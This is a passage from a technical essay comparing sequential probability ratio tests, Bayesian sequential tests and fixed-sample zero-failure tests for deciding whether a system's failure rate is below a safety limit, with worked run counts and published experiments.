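Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, object that people use Wald's limits very often even though they don't guarantee that either risk of error stays within its target. They name two packages for the statistical language R that apply these limits. The simplest repair is to use 1/α and β as the limits, here 20 and 1/20, which keeps both risks within their targets. A system without failures then passes after 332 runs instead of 326, which seems a small enough increase for a safety test to accept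 in return for the guarantee.

Fischer and Ramdas also propose a way to recover the evidence wasted by overshoot. Before each observation, they scale up the next change in the ratio as far as the error guarantee allows, and they count any ratio beyond a limit as equal to that limit. In their simulations, this test guaranteed both risks and still needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate version. The method helps little on the passing side of a test for rare failures, because the ratio overshoots by less than 1% there. Fischer and Ramdas recommend the ordinary SPRT with exact limits when those are available, and the exact risks are not hard to compute for runs scored 0 or 1.

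### How many runs to expect

The number of runs depends on luck, but Wald found a formula for its average. It rests on an identity: the average final score equals the average number of runs times the average change in score per run. If the final score is taken to be exactly one of the two limits, then

expected runs ≈ [P(pass) × 2.944 − P(reject) × 2.944] ÷ average change per run.

For the good system, the average change per run is 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674. It passes 95% of the time, so the average total when the test stops is 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.650. Dividing this by the average change gives about 393 runs. For the bad system, the average change is −0.01407, which gives about 188 runs.

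Between them, at a failure probability of 0.39%, gains and losses cancel on average. The formula then becomes 0 ÷ 0, but a version based on squared scores still works. It multiplies the distances to the two limits and divides by the product of the gain and the loss, giving 2.944² ÷ (0.00905 × 2.303), or about 416 runs.

These figures ignore overshoot, and in this example that matters more for the number of runs than it did for the risks:

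| True failure probability | Average change in score per run | Expected runs, Wald's formula | Expected runs, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (good) | +0.00674 | 393 | about 415 |
| 0.39% (no drift) | 0 | 416 | about 530 |
| 1% (bad) | −0.01407 | 188 | about 247 |

Younes says the formula is good when the two hypotheses are close together and shows that it is less accurate when they are far apart. Here they differ by a factor of ten. A tester who plans for 188 runs per bad system would need almost a third more on average.

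Test length also varies widely around the averages. About 72% of good systems pass at run 326, the earliest opportunity, and 90% have passed by run 581, but about 2% are still undecided after run 837. Among systems with a failure probability of 0.39%, about 15% are still undecided at that point. The longest tests tend to involve systems like these, in the indifference region, where the outcome matters least.

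### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

The SPRT owes much of its reputation to a theorem that Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). The theorem concerns an SPRT that compares two exact failure probabilities, one for a good system and one for a bad system. Any other test, including a fixed-sample test, whose false-pass and false-fail risks are both no higher needs at least as many runs on average at each of those probabilities.

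The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong". A test cannot save runs on good systems even by using more runs on bad ones.

The theorem guarantees the SPRT's efficiency only at the two chosen failure probabilities. The error guarantees extend further, because a system that fails more often than the bad one is even less likely to pass, and one that fails less often than the good one is even less likely to be rejected. Between the two probabilities, however, the SPRT can take more observations on average than a fixed plan. In an example from Younes with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and both risks at 0.01%, the best fixed plan takes 326 observations (the match with the running example is a coincidence), while the SPRT takes 510 on average at the point without drift. At that point, the SPRT's average number of observations grows with the square of the logarithm of the permitted risk,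 whereas the fixed plan's number grows only with the logarithm, so the SPRT must eventually need more observations as the permitted risks shrink.

The theorem also doesn't cover the maximum number of runs, which is unlimited for the SPRT. The comparison with fixed plans covers what a tester loses by setting a maximum. In 1957, Kiefer and Weiss suggested minimising the expected number of runs at a third failure probability, chosen so that the largest expected number of runs at any failure probability is as low as possible. Younes leaves this design aside because the tester can no longer specify the two risks directly. They depend on a set of weights in a way that nobody has worked out exactly.

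Zhang and colleagues state the SPRT's optimality for observations that are independent and all drawn from the same distribution. The result also compares the SPRT only with tests that match its true risks, which can differ from the risks the tester asked for. With Wald's limits, the running example has a false-fail risk of 2.3%, less than half the 5% the tester allowed, so a test that used the full 5% might well need fewer runs. The SPRT is optimal for the requested risks only when its limits are exact, and software rarely uses exact limits.

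### What a narrower gap costs

A tester can narrow the gap between good and bad by raising the "good" failure probability towards 1%, but at a steep price. The table keeps the bad system at 1% and both risks at 5%, and uses Wald's formula for the averages:

| Failure probability of the good system | Expected runs if good | Expected runs if bad | Expected runs at the point without drift | Runs to pass without a failure |
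|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 393 | 188 | 416 | 326 |
| 0.5% | 1,713 | 1,363 | 2,483 | 585 |
| 0.8% | 12,219 | 11,351 | 19,252 | 1,459 |
| 0.9% | 50,708 | 48,974 | 81,505 | 2,917 |

From 0.8% to 0.9%, the gap halves and the averages roughly quadruple, as they would for a fixed sample. A narrower gap proportionally reduces the evidence from each safe run and each failure. The evidence from safe runs and the evidence from failures also come closer to cancelling out, so the average evidence per run shrinks with the square of the gap. The last column only doubles because it assumes no failures, so nothing offsets the evidence from safe runs. A system far better than the tester required can therefore pass even a demanding test fairly quickly. One that practically never fails would pass the last test in 2,917 runs, while one that only just counts as good needs about 50,000 on average.

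Reducing both error risks tenfold adds far fewer runs than reducing both hypothesized rates tenfold. In the running example, cutting the risks from 5% to 0.5% raises the expected number of runs from 393 to 778 for a good system, and from 416 to 1,345 at the point without drift. Lowering the hypothesized rates to 0.01% and 0.1% multiplies the runs by about ten.

### How sequential testing entered model checking

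In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons used the SPRT to verify computer systems. They wanted to check claims such as "with probability at least 0.99, a message arrives within five seconds" for systems too complex for numerical methods. Their procedure simulates the system, checks the property on each simulated path, and passes the results to the SPRT, with an indifference region around the required probability. They chose the SPRT because it needs few samples on average. That average was typically very low in trials with 5,000 simulated tests at each of 201 success probabilities. A tester can begin with loose error bounds to get a quick answer and tighten them later.

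Some of the properties that Younes and Simmons test contain a probability themselves, so judging a single run takes a statistical test, which can err. They therefore modified the SPRT to stop only when the evidence would be sufficient at any error rates up to stated maximums. This takes more runs, and sometimes no number of runs is enough. Suppose the judge of each run may miss up to 10% of failures and wrongly flag up to 2% of safe runs. A good system in the running example could show a failure rate from 0.09% to 2.1%, and a bad one from 0.9% to 3.0%. If the observed rate settles at 1.5%, more runs can't show whether the system is good or bad.

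Some of this literature states the SPRT's decision rules backwards, so anyone implementing the test from it should check them. The 2002 paper and the overview by Legay and Delahaye both divide the probability of the data if the property fails by the probability if it holds, and then accept that the property holds when this ratio is large. A program that followed these rules would pass bad systems and reject good ones. Younes states the rules correctly.

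### The Bayesian version

The SPRT needs two exact failure probabilities. Zuliani and colleagues use a sequential test that needs only the safety limit and a prior. As before, let s be the success probability and c the lowest acceptable value, here 0.99. The tester chooses a Beta prior and a threshold T greater than 1, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the system once and record whether the run was safe.
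2. Update the Beta posterior with the result.
3. Compute F, the posterior probability that s is below c, and from it the Bayes factor in favour of a good system: B = (prior odds that the system is bad) × (1 − F) ÷ F.
4. Pass the system if B is above T, reject it if B is below 1/T, and otherwise go back to step 1.

This is the true Bayes factor, not the posterior odds that some of the work on controllers used in its place.

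Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of either kind of error is at most 1/T. The reasoning resembles the argument for Wald's limits: every series of results that ends in a pass is more than T times as probable under "good" as under "bad", and adding up all such series gives the bound. They add that the bound does not depend on the prior. The number 1/T indeed does not, but what it measures does. "The probability of the data if the system is bad" is an average over all bad systems, weighted by the prior, and so the error bound is an average too. Under a uniform prior most bad systems are easy to catch, so the average says little about a system just over the limit:

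| T | Error bound, 1/T | Safe runs needed to pass without a failure | Chance that a system at the 1% limit passes this way | The same chance averaged over all bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 83% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 69 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 239 | 9.1% | 0.04% |
| 1,881 | 0.05% | 298 | 5.0% | 0.02% |

The true chance of a borderline system passing is even higher, because it may also pass after a failure. A regulator who reads "error at most 0.1%" as the risk of passing a system at the limit would underestimate that risk by a factor of at least 90. With T = 20, the test can also reject too early, because a failure in either of the first two runs is enough for rejection, whereas the SPRT never rejects a system for one failure.

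The posterior probability depends on the prior odds as well as the threshold. If the tester considers the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, as Zuliani and colleagues do in their main experiment, T = 1,000 means odds of at least 1,000 to 1 in favour of a system that passes. If the tester instead takes the uniform prior at face value, the odds start at 99 to 1 against the system and end at only about 10 to 1 in favour. Reaching a 95% posterior probability from that prior requires T = 1,881, which takes 298 safe runs, the same number as in the fixed-sample test. Statisticians disagree about whether checking after every run weakens such a posterior guarantee.

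The experiment tested a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine, with random faults in its oxygen, speed and pressure sensors. Each fault lasts a second, and the engine shuts down if two or more sensors are faulty at once. A run covers 100 seconds and counts as a failure if the fuel flow stays at zero for a full second. With T = 1,000 and uniform priors, the tests ended as follows:

| Average seconds between faults (oxygen, speed, pressure) | Estimated success probability | Result for c = 0.9 | Result for c = 0.99 |
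|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | rejected after 8 runs | rejected after 2 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | rejected after 710 | rejected after 8 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.978 | passed after 44 | rejected after 1,626 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.997 | passed after 44 | passed after 239 |

The three tests that passed at 44 or 239 runs must have had no failures, because those are exactly the points where B first exceeds 1,000 if no run fails. The two longest tests were of systems just below the required success probability. Zuliani and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method has no indifference region, so the tester doesn't have to choose in advance what difference from the required probability is too small to matter. But systems close to the required probability still take many runs. The longest test took 3,995 seconds, with about one second spent on the statistics.

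They repeated the tests with priors concentrated around the true success probability. The 710 runs fell to 255 and the 1,626 to 1,463, while the shortest tests stayed the same length. But they got those priors by first estimating the success probability of the same simulated controller, and the counts exclude the runs used for that estimate.

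## Which test uses fewer runs, and what is a known maximum worth?

A test that judges a system by its runs needs at least 299 runs to pass it, if the limit on failure probability is 1% and the false-pass risk is 5%. This minimum applies to Bayesian and frequentist tests, whether fixed or sequential. Suppose a test passes any system that completes its first n runs without a failure. A system with failure probability p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it passes at least that often. When p is at the 1% limit, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, the length of the classical zero-failure test.

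The only way around this is to make the decision partly random. For example, a tester could toss a coin after 230 safe runs and pass the system on heads, which keeps the false-pass risk just under 5%. But this uses almost all of the permitted risk, so a system that got tails would have practically no way to pass.

If a test passes systems sooner without randomizing its decision, its false-pass risk at the limit must be higher than 5%. For example, with a threshold of 1,000, the Bayes factor test of Zuliani and colleagues can pass a system after 239 runs, partly because its guarantee at the limit is weaker.

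Wald's formula for the expected number of runs approximates the SPRT's average and is a strict lower bound on the average for every test. If both risks are at most 5%, no test of the running example can average fewer than 393 runs on good systems or 188 on bad ones.

### The tests side by side

The table compares the zero-failure test, the fixed plan that allows two failures, and the SPRT with Wald's limits. Each fixed plan appears twice, first with all its runs carried out and then with testing stopped as soon as the system has failed too often to pass.

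| Test | Passes when | Expected runs, p = 0.1% | Expected runs, p = 0.39% | Expected runs, p = 1% | Maximum | False-pass risk | False-fail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure, all runs | 299 runs, no failure | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Zero-failure, stopped at the first failure | same | 259 | 176 | 95 | 299 | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Two failures allowed, all runs | 628 runs, at most 2 failures | 628 | 628 | 628 | 628 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
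| Two failures allowed, stopped at the third | same | 624 | 528 | 294 | 628 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| SPRT | likelihood ratio reaches 19 | 415 | 530 | 247 | none | 5.1% | 2.3% |

The zero-failure test uses the fewest runs in every column, but it rejects a quarter of the good systems. It averages fewer than 393 runs on good systems only because it exceeds the 5% cap on false fails. This high rate of false fails may not matter to a tester who expects systems far better than "good". A system that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of passing the zero-failure test, which takes 295 runs on average for such a system. The SPRT takes about 334, and the two-failure plan 628.

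For a tester who needs to keep both risks low, the fair comparison is between the SPRT and the two-failure plan stopped at the third failure, because their risks are almost equal. The SPRT uses a third fewer runs on good systems and 16% fewer on bad ones. At a failure probability of 0.39%, where the SPRT's score does not drift up or down on average, the two tests use almost the same number of runs.

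The SPRT passes a system with no failures at run 326, not 299, because part of its permitted false-pass risk is left for systems that fail at least once and still pass. Bad systems that pass without a failure account for 3.8 percentage points of that risk, and bad systems that pass after one or more failures account for the other 1.3. If the test passed failure-free systems at run 299, the first group would account for 4.95 points, and the test could pass almost no system that had failed even once.

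### Even a "fixed" test can stop early

Stopping a zero-failure test at its first failure changes neither of its risks. The system can no longer pass, so the remaining runs cannot affect the verdict. The expected number of runs falls to

[1 − (1 − p)²⁹⁹] ÷ p,

which is only 95 for a system at the limit.

The same reasoning works for plans that allow some failures. Wang and Boukai (2025), in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data*, describe it for clinical trials that monitor side effects. They calculate the number of patients and the critical number of side effects for the best fixed-sample test, then stop the trial as soon as the count exceeds the critical number. Their null hypothesis is that side effects are rare, so exceeding the critical number rejects the null, whereas in a safety test it rejects the system. Stopping early to pass a system saves almost no runs.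 In the plan with 628 runs, a pass is certain at run 626 at the earliest, when even failures in both remaining runs would be within the allowance.

Most of the apparent advantage of sequential tests on bad systems comes from stopping once the verdict is settled. When p is 1%, stopping the fixed plan at the third failure instead of completing all 628 runs saves 334 runs on average. Switching from that plan to the SPRT saves only another 47. Comparing the SPRT with a fixed plan that continues after its verdict is settled attributes both savings to the SPRT.

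A "fixed-sample" test may well use a variable number of runs and fix only the maximum. Ghosh and colleagues list an exactly computable number of runs among the advantages of their test for controllers, but they stop each round at the first counterexample. If 99.9% of runs respect the bound under test, a round of up to 1,287 runs takes about 724 on average. The maximum applies only to a single round, because the number of rounds needed to find a bound isn't known in advance.

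### Experiments that count runs

Published comparisons often report savings much larger than a third. Early stopping may not account for all of these savings, because the methods usually differ in other ways too.

Zuliani and colleagues point out that, with an indifference region, the SPRT's expected sample size can be much larger than that of the best fixed plan, but they give no run counts for the SPRT. Their experiments on fixed samples concern estimation. Their method draws runs until an interval of a chosen width contains the success probability with, say, 99% posterior probability. They compare this method with the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a formula that gives a sufficient number of runs in advance.

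For the simulated fuel controller and an interval of plus or minus one percentage point, the formula requires 23,026 runs. The sequential method needed 15,205 runs when sensor faults were most frequent and the controller succeeded about 36% of the time, but only 227 when faults were least frequent and it succeeded over 99% of the time. In a separate simulation with a success probability of 99.99%, a much narrower interval and a stricter guarantee, the sequential method averaged 6,662 runs, while the formula required 5,756,463.

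Early stopping explains less of this than it appears to. The formula holds for any success probability, so it has to allow for the hardest case, a system that succeeds half the time, and even then it requires more runs than necessary. For that case, an ordinary fixed plan based on the normal distribution needs about 16,587 runs, and the sequential method averaged 16,582. At the other extreme, 227 is exactly the number of runs in a Bayesian zero-failure test with a uniform prior, a 2% safety limit and α = 1%. A tester who knew that the controller was very reliable could have computed it beforehand. The sequential method doesn't require this knowledge, which is valuable in estimation but less so in a safety test, where the limit already determines which failure probabilities matter.

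A direct comparison with the SPRT appears in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, a study of two simulated robots that wander at random on a square grid. The property is that they collide within K steps with a probability of at most 50%. Both tests are sequential. The Bayesian one uses a uniform prior and stops on a Bayes factor, while the SPRT needs an indifference region of half-width ε around 50%. The study ran each case 50 times and ended any test that took more than 30 minutes. These are the average numbers of samples with both error bounds at 1%:

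| Grid and K | Bayesian test | SPRT, ε = 0.01 | SPRT, ε = 0.001 | Property holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, K = 3 | 20 | 256 | 2,048 | yes |
| 6 × 6, K = 3 | 8 | undecided | undecided | yes |
| 4 × 4, K = 8 | 3,818 | 3,604 | 38,666 | no |
| 6 × 6, K = 8 | 33 | 348 | 4,096 | yes |
| 8 × 8, K = 8 | 12 | 225 | 2,048 | yes |
| 10 × 10, K = 8 | 8 | undecided | undecided | yes |

The study concludes that the Bayesian method is superior, partly because the SPRT reached no decision when the robots started too far apart to collide. But these are the easiest cases for Wald's ordinary SPRT. With ε = 0.01, it compares collision probabilities of 49% and 51%, and it passes a pair of robots after 115 samples without a collision. The cases went undecided because the study used its own implementation of a more general SPRT, which treats a collision probability of zero as part of the indifference region.

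The tenfold differences in the other cases come mainly from ε. An SPRT set to distinguish 49% from 51% needs extra runs for that precision even if the true probability is close to zero. Judging by the run counts, the collision probability is about 52% in the one case in the table where the property fails. The precision was needed there, and the SPRT with ε = 0.01 took slightly fewer samples than the Bayesian test. With both error bounds at 0.1%, the difference grew, with the SPRT taking 6,144 samples and the Bayesian test 8,786.

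The smallest counts are also hard to interpret. Both tests evaluated the evidence only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on samples, so a count of 8 means that between 5 and 8 samples would have been enough. According to the published algorithm, each evaluation uses a new set of samples, in which case a test that ends at 8 has drawn 15 in total (1 + 2 + 4 + 8).

The study also covered nested properties, where judging each sample requires its own test. The Bayesian method needed between 16 and 63 samples on average for the outer test, while the SPRT never finished within 30 minutes. The study reports that the choice of prior had only a minor effect, but in one case changing from a uniform prior to one that favoured high probabilities raised the average from 122 samples to 208.

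### What a known maximum buys

A known maximum number of runs lets the tester reserve money, machines and time before the first run. The SPRT still hasn't reached a decision on a few good systems long after the average test has ended. A test laboratory that examines hundreds of systems a year can plan with averages because long and short tests balance out, but a company with a single system and a fixed launch date can't. If each run means driving on public roads, whether the test happens may depend on the maximum.

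A known maximum also lets the tester start every run at once. With 628 machines, the two-failure plan takes as long as one run. The SPRT uses a third less machine time on a good system, but if the tester waits for each result before starting the next run, it takes about 415 times as long. For software that runs on rented computers, finishing sooner may matter more than saving about 200 runs.

When a tester runs trials in parallel and checks the results as they come in, the evidence looks worse than it is, because a crash usually ends a run early and failures therefore tend to arrive first. To avoid this, the tester has to count the runs in the order they started, even if that means waiting for a slow one.

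A regulator can check a fixed plan with two numbers, the runs planned and the failures allowed. This is convenient, but both sides could also sign the SPRT's small table of stopping points before testing begins. With either test, the regulator needs the rule to stay the same after it is agreed.

The strongest reason for a maximum is probably that an SPRT in the indifference region can take more runs than a fixed plan, even where its average is lower. If the tester raises the "good" failure probability to 0.9%, a fixed plan needs about 102,000 runs. At the failure probability where the SPRT is slowest, it averages about 81,500 runs, but roughly a quarter of tests take more than 102,000.

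A fixed plan also makes the failure probability easier to estimate. Two failures in 628 runs suggest a rate of about 0.3%, and the tester knew beforehand how precise the estimate would be. If a test stops because the results look unusually good or bad, the raw failure rate exaggerates how good or bad the system is. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-Z)*, correct for this bias with an estimator that accounts for when and why the test stopped.

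### Putting a cap on the SPRT

Sequential tests can have all of these benefits too, because a tester can set a maximum number of runs for them. The table gives three capped designs for the running example, each of which keeps both risks below 5%.

| Design | Expected runs, p = 0.1% | Expected runs, p = 0.39% | Expected runs, p = 1% | Maximum | False-pass risk | False-fail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
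| SPRT with a cap | 404 | 427 | 231 | 837 | 4.97% | 4.4% |
| Three batches | 417 | 531 | 421 | 837 | 4.98% | 3.7% |
| Two-failure plan with predicted passes | 572 | 514 | 293 | 630 | 4.97% | 2.6% |

The simplest cap is to stop at a chosen run and reject any system that has not passed by then. This can't raise the false-pass risk, since it only turns possible passes into rejections, but it does raise the false-fail risk. In the running example, that increase is acceptable because the SPRT's false-fail risk is well below the permitted 5%.

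With a cap at run 837, the rule becomes very short:

- Pass the system at run 327 if it has not failed, at run 581 if it has failed once, and at run 837 if it has failed twice.
- Reject it at the third failure, or at the second if that comes by run 185.

A system fails the test at its third failure because it could not then pass before run 1,092. The earliest any system can pass is one run later than in Wald's version, which would give a false-pass risk of 5.005%.

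The capped test needs fewer runs on average than the SPRT without a cap, even for good and bad systems. This does not contradict the theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz, because the capped test has a higher false-fail risk. Compared with the two-failure plan stopped at the third failure, the capped test needs 35% fewer runs on good systems and 21% fewer on bad ones, but its maximum is a third higher. A laboratory testing 100 systems, half of them good and half bad, would need about 31,800 runs with the capped test and about 45,900 with the two-failure plan.

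If the cap has to be low, rejecting every undecided system can mean rejecting too many safe ones. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya, 2020) instead proposes a test that uses Wald's two limits up to the maximum, N, and then, if still undecided, compares the likelihood ratio with γ, a limit below Wald's upper one. The accompanying software sets γ so that the risk of wrongly rejecting the null is as close as possible to the permitted level without exceeding it.

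One example uses water quality data from San Pedro Bay, California, where 12 of 46 monitoring stations failed a sediment standard. The null hypothesis was that the true proportion of failing stations is 3%, the highest the rules accept, and the permitted risk of wrongly rejecting it was 0.5%. To reject the null, the likelihood ratio had to reach 160 at any station before the last, but only 18.82 at the 46th. In the original order of the data, the test rejected the null at the 15th station. Across a million random orderings, it took 21 stations on average and reached the same verdict about 99% of the time.

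Pramanik and colleagues compared this test with a fixed sample of size N in simulations that permitted a 0.5% risk of wrongly rejecting the null and a 20% risk of wrongly keeping it. On average, their test used less than half of N when the null was true and about 80% of N when the alternative was true. However, the risk of wrongly keeping the null rose from 20% to at most 22%. The increase is larger for an older version of the capped SPRT, which has a 26% risk of missing an effect that the fixed test misses 20% of the time. If the null is "unsafe", the test saves more runs on unsafe systems than on safe ones. The saving under a true null shrinks when the two permitted risks are closer together, and it averaged only 20% to 30% when the permitted risk of wrongly rejecting the null was 5%.

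In their design, the user sets N and the two risks, and the software calculates the alternative hypothesis from them. A safety tester may not want this. For a test with 628 runs and a 1% limit, the "good" failure probability would be roughly 0.3%, even if the tester would have chosen a different value. They advise users to check the implied alternative before starting.

They also show that an unsuitable prior can eliminate the benefit of stopping early. For comparisons of two group means, they tested their method against a sequential Bayes factor test whose prior for the alternative is concentrated around "no difference". When there was no difference, the Bayes factor test almost never stopped before the maximum sample size, whereas theirs used about 20% of it. The two hypotheses' predictions were so similar that the data could provide little evidence for the null.

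Ho and Thomas report results from regular use at the software company Atlassian, which runs experiments to test whether changes improve its products. To set the cap, they start from the fixed sample size, simulate thousands of experiments in which the change has the smallest effect worth detecting, and raise the cap until the capped test detects that effect about as often as the fixed test would. An experiment still undecided at the cap counts as showing no effect. The median saving compared with the fixed plans was 45.5%, and more than three quarters of the decisions came from crossing the limit for giving up on a change. The saving depends partly on what Atlassian tests, because most software changes make no measurable difference. In a safety test, the saving would depend on how many of the candidates are bad.

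### Testing in a few batches

A capped SPRT still requires the tester to check the results after each run, so the runs can't all be done in parallel. In a multistage test, the tester checks the results at only a few points fixed in advance. *Signal Recovery With Multistage Tests And Without Sparsity Constraints* (Xing and Fellouris, 2022) reviews a three-stage test devised by Lorden. The tester may accept the null hypothesis at one early point, may reject it at another, and must decide at the final point. At each point, the tester compares the average log-likelihood ratio per observation with a threshold.

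As the permitted risks shrink towards zero, the fixed sample size for normally distributed data and equal risks approaches four times the SPRT's average. In the running example, the fixed sample is 2.8 times the SPRT's average for good systems and 5.8 times for bad ones, although stopping as soon as the verdict is settled would reduce the second figure to about 2.3. The three-stage test's average approaches the SPRT's under both hypotheses as the risks shrink, so two early looks at the data are enough to achieve the SPRT's full saving in that limit.

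This holds only if the two risks are not too unequal, which is a serious restriction for safety tests. A tester might accept a false-pass risk of one in a million but a false-fail risk of 5%. For such cases Xing and Fellouris add further points at which the tester can only accept or only reject. They prove that their version matches the SPRT's average in the limit however unequal the risks are. A proof about vanishing risks does not say how well a test does at 5%, but the running example can be worked out exactly:

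1. Run the system 328 times. Pass it if it never fails, reject it if it fails three times or more, and otherwise continue.
2. Run it another 253 times. Pass it if it has failed only once in total, reject it if it has failed three times or more, and otherwise continue.
3. Run it another 256 times. Pass it if there are no further failures.

On good systems this takes 417 runs on average, almost the same as the SPRT, and 72% of them pass after the first batch. With enough machines, the whole test finishes in at most the time of three runs. The savings on bad systems largely disappear, because the first batch always takes 328 runs. A tester with fewer machines can recover some of those savings by stopping a batch at the third failure.

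The simulations by Pramanik and colleagues also suggest that checking the data more often saves few observations. In most settings, their test, which checks after every observation, had a similar average sample size to a design that checks only five times. The difference was clearest when the null hypothesis was true and the permitted risk of rejecting it was 0.5%. Checking every time then reduced the average sample size by about 3% to 8%.

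### Predicting the verdict of a fixed test

A tester who has already agreed on a fixed plan may want to stop early without replacing it. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a way to do this. After each observation, the tester calculates how likely the fixed test is to reject the null hypothesis at the planned end if the null is true for all the remaining data. In a safety test, this means assuming that the system is exactly at the limit for the rest of the runs. If a pass is still very likely under this pessimistic assumption, the tester stops and passes the system.

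Let Q be this predicted probability and γ the value at which testing stops, for example 95%. When the null is true, Q starts at the fixed test's risk of wrongly rejecting the null. It then moves up and down, but on average it stays where it is. If such a quantity starts at 4.75%, the probability that it ever reaches 95% is at most 4.75 ÷ 95, or 5%. So if the tester plans a slightly stricter fixed test, with a risk of 4.75%, the version with early stopping has a risk of no more than 5%. The idea goes back to stochastic curtailment, a method from 1982. Holmes and Walker extend it to tests for which Q drifts on average, and they set γ by simulation instead of by this bound. In one example this lowers γ from 95% to 88%, which lets the test stop sooner at the same risk.

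Their main example tests whether the mean of normally distributed data is above zero. A fixed test with 500 observations detects the chosen effect 90% of the time. The version with early stopping needs a maximum of 509 observations to match that rate, and it stops after 400 on average when the effect is real. Half of the tests end between 342 and 467 observations. When the null is true, almost every test runs to the maximum. They also propose stopping without a rejection once the fixed test has become very unlikely to detect the effect. This can't increase the risk of wrongly rejecting the null.

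The method was applied to completed data from a trial of aspirin after a stroke, with more than 19,000 patients. The predicted probability passed 95% after seven of the fifteen months analysed, and the verdict matched that of the full analysis.

A 20% saving is worth a 2% higher maximum, but the SPRT saves considerably more. It would average about 280 observations for the same effect and risks. The tester can move the new method towards the SPRT by lowering γ. In a simulation with the maximum held at 500, lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.1 cut the average from 384 observations to 244, but it also reduced the chance of detecting the effect from about 90% to 82%.

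Holmes and Walker compare their method with a test based on an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the test stops. With a maximum of 510 observations, their test detected the effect 91% of the time and the e-process only 44%. They conclude that e-process tests lose a lot of power and often need nearly twice the sample. Much of this loss comes from their choice of e-process, whose prior over effects has a standard deviation of 1, although the true effect in the simulation is 0.13. A likelihood ratio comparing an effect of 0.13 with the null is also an e-process, and it would detect the effect about 80% of the time with the same guarantee and maximum.

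The method saves less when failures are rare. It saves no runs in the zero-failure test. The stricter plan has 304 runs, and the predicted chance of a pass first reaches 95% after 299 safe runs, which is when the ordinary test would have ended and is the minimum for any test. In the two-failure plan, the stricter version has 635 runs. A system now passes at run 553 if it has not failed, at run 600 after one failure and at run 630 after two. Good systems take 572 runs on average instead of 624, a saving of 8%, and the maximum rises by only two runs. The capped SPRT saves about four times as much on good systems, but its maximum is 837 runs and it is somewhat more likely to reject a good system.

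## Does either test depend on how the runs are distributed?

Like the SPRT, the fixed-sample test of Ghosh and colleagues "imposes no restriction on the distribution of trajectories". They claim this as an advantage of their test, in addition to its known number of runs, but it is not an advantage over the SPRT.

Suppose one system has 1,000 equally likely paths, ten of which end in failure. Another has infinitely many paths, and the failing ones have a total probability of 1%. If the tester records only "safe" or "failure" for each run, nobody could tell which system produced a given record. When runs are independent and each fails with probability p, any particular record with k failures in n runs has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, regardless of anything else about the paths. Both systems have p = 1%, so each has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

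The SPRT divides the value of that same expression at p = 0.1% by its value at p = 1%, so it also treats the two systems alike. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free. It comes from scoring each run as safe or a failure and doesn't depend on fixing the number of runs in advance.

### Tests that use measurements

Scoring each run only as a pass or a fail discards information. If the rule is to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians, a run with a closest distance of 1.01 metres counts the same as one with a closest distance of five metres. A tester who uses the distances themselves can learn much more from each run, but the usual tests then need a model of how the distances vary.

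Suppose the closest distance follows a normal distribution with a known spread. The average distance is then 3.09 standard deviations above the limit for a system that fails in 0.1% of runs, and 2.33 above it for one that fails in 1%. An SPRT that compares these two distributions needs about 11 runs on average for the good system, instead of about 415.

A car's distances might follow the good system's curve in 98.5% of runs, but in the other 1.5% its camera cuts out and it hits the pedestrian. This car fails in 1.6% of runs, yet this SPRT passes it more than 80% of the time, usually before the camera has cut out once. A fixed-sample test of the average distance needs 19 runs and passes the same car more than 70% of the time. The zero-failure test, which doesn't use the distances, passes it 0.8% of the time. The risk comes from assuming a bell curve, whether the test is sequential or fixed-sample.

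Some methods use measurements without assuming how they are distributed. *A probabilistic approach for validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2005) describes one that uses only the worst result. After 299 independent runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of future runs will stay within the largest deviation seen so far. The calculation is the same as in the zero-failure test, because the statement is wrong only if none of the 299 runs fell in the worst 1%.

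Another method uses the average of a score that always lies between 0 and 1, such as the severity of harm. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound again gives a sufficient number of runs,

N ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²),

to estimate the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. This is again far more than most cases need. In one of their simulations, Gietelink and colleagues achieved with 100 runs an accuracy for which the bound demands 2,559.

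One can also adapt the SPRT to such scores. In the running example, a safe run multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0091 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. For a run with harm score X, the tester can use the point in between on a straight line:

multiplier = 1.0091 − 0.9091 × X.

The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the average harm is 1%, and lower if the harm is greater. In either case the running product is an e-process, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the harm scores are distributed. The same reasoning applied to the reciprocal of the product limits the risk of wrongly rejecting a system with an average harm of 0.1% or less. It takes about nine harmless runs to offset a run with a harm score of 0.1, and 254 to offset a complete failure. Because the verdict is about average harm, frequent minor harms can count as much as a rare disaster.

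### Ten runs of the same scenario

A distribution-free test still assumes that the runs are independent and reflect the conditions of real use, and that the system doesn't change during testing. Violating any of these assumptions can do far more damage than choosing the less efficient test.

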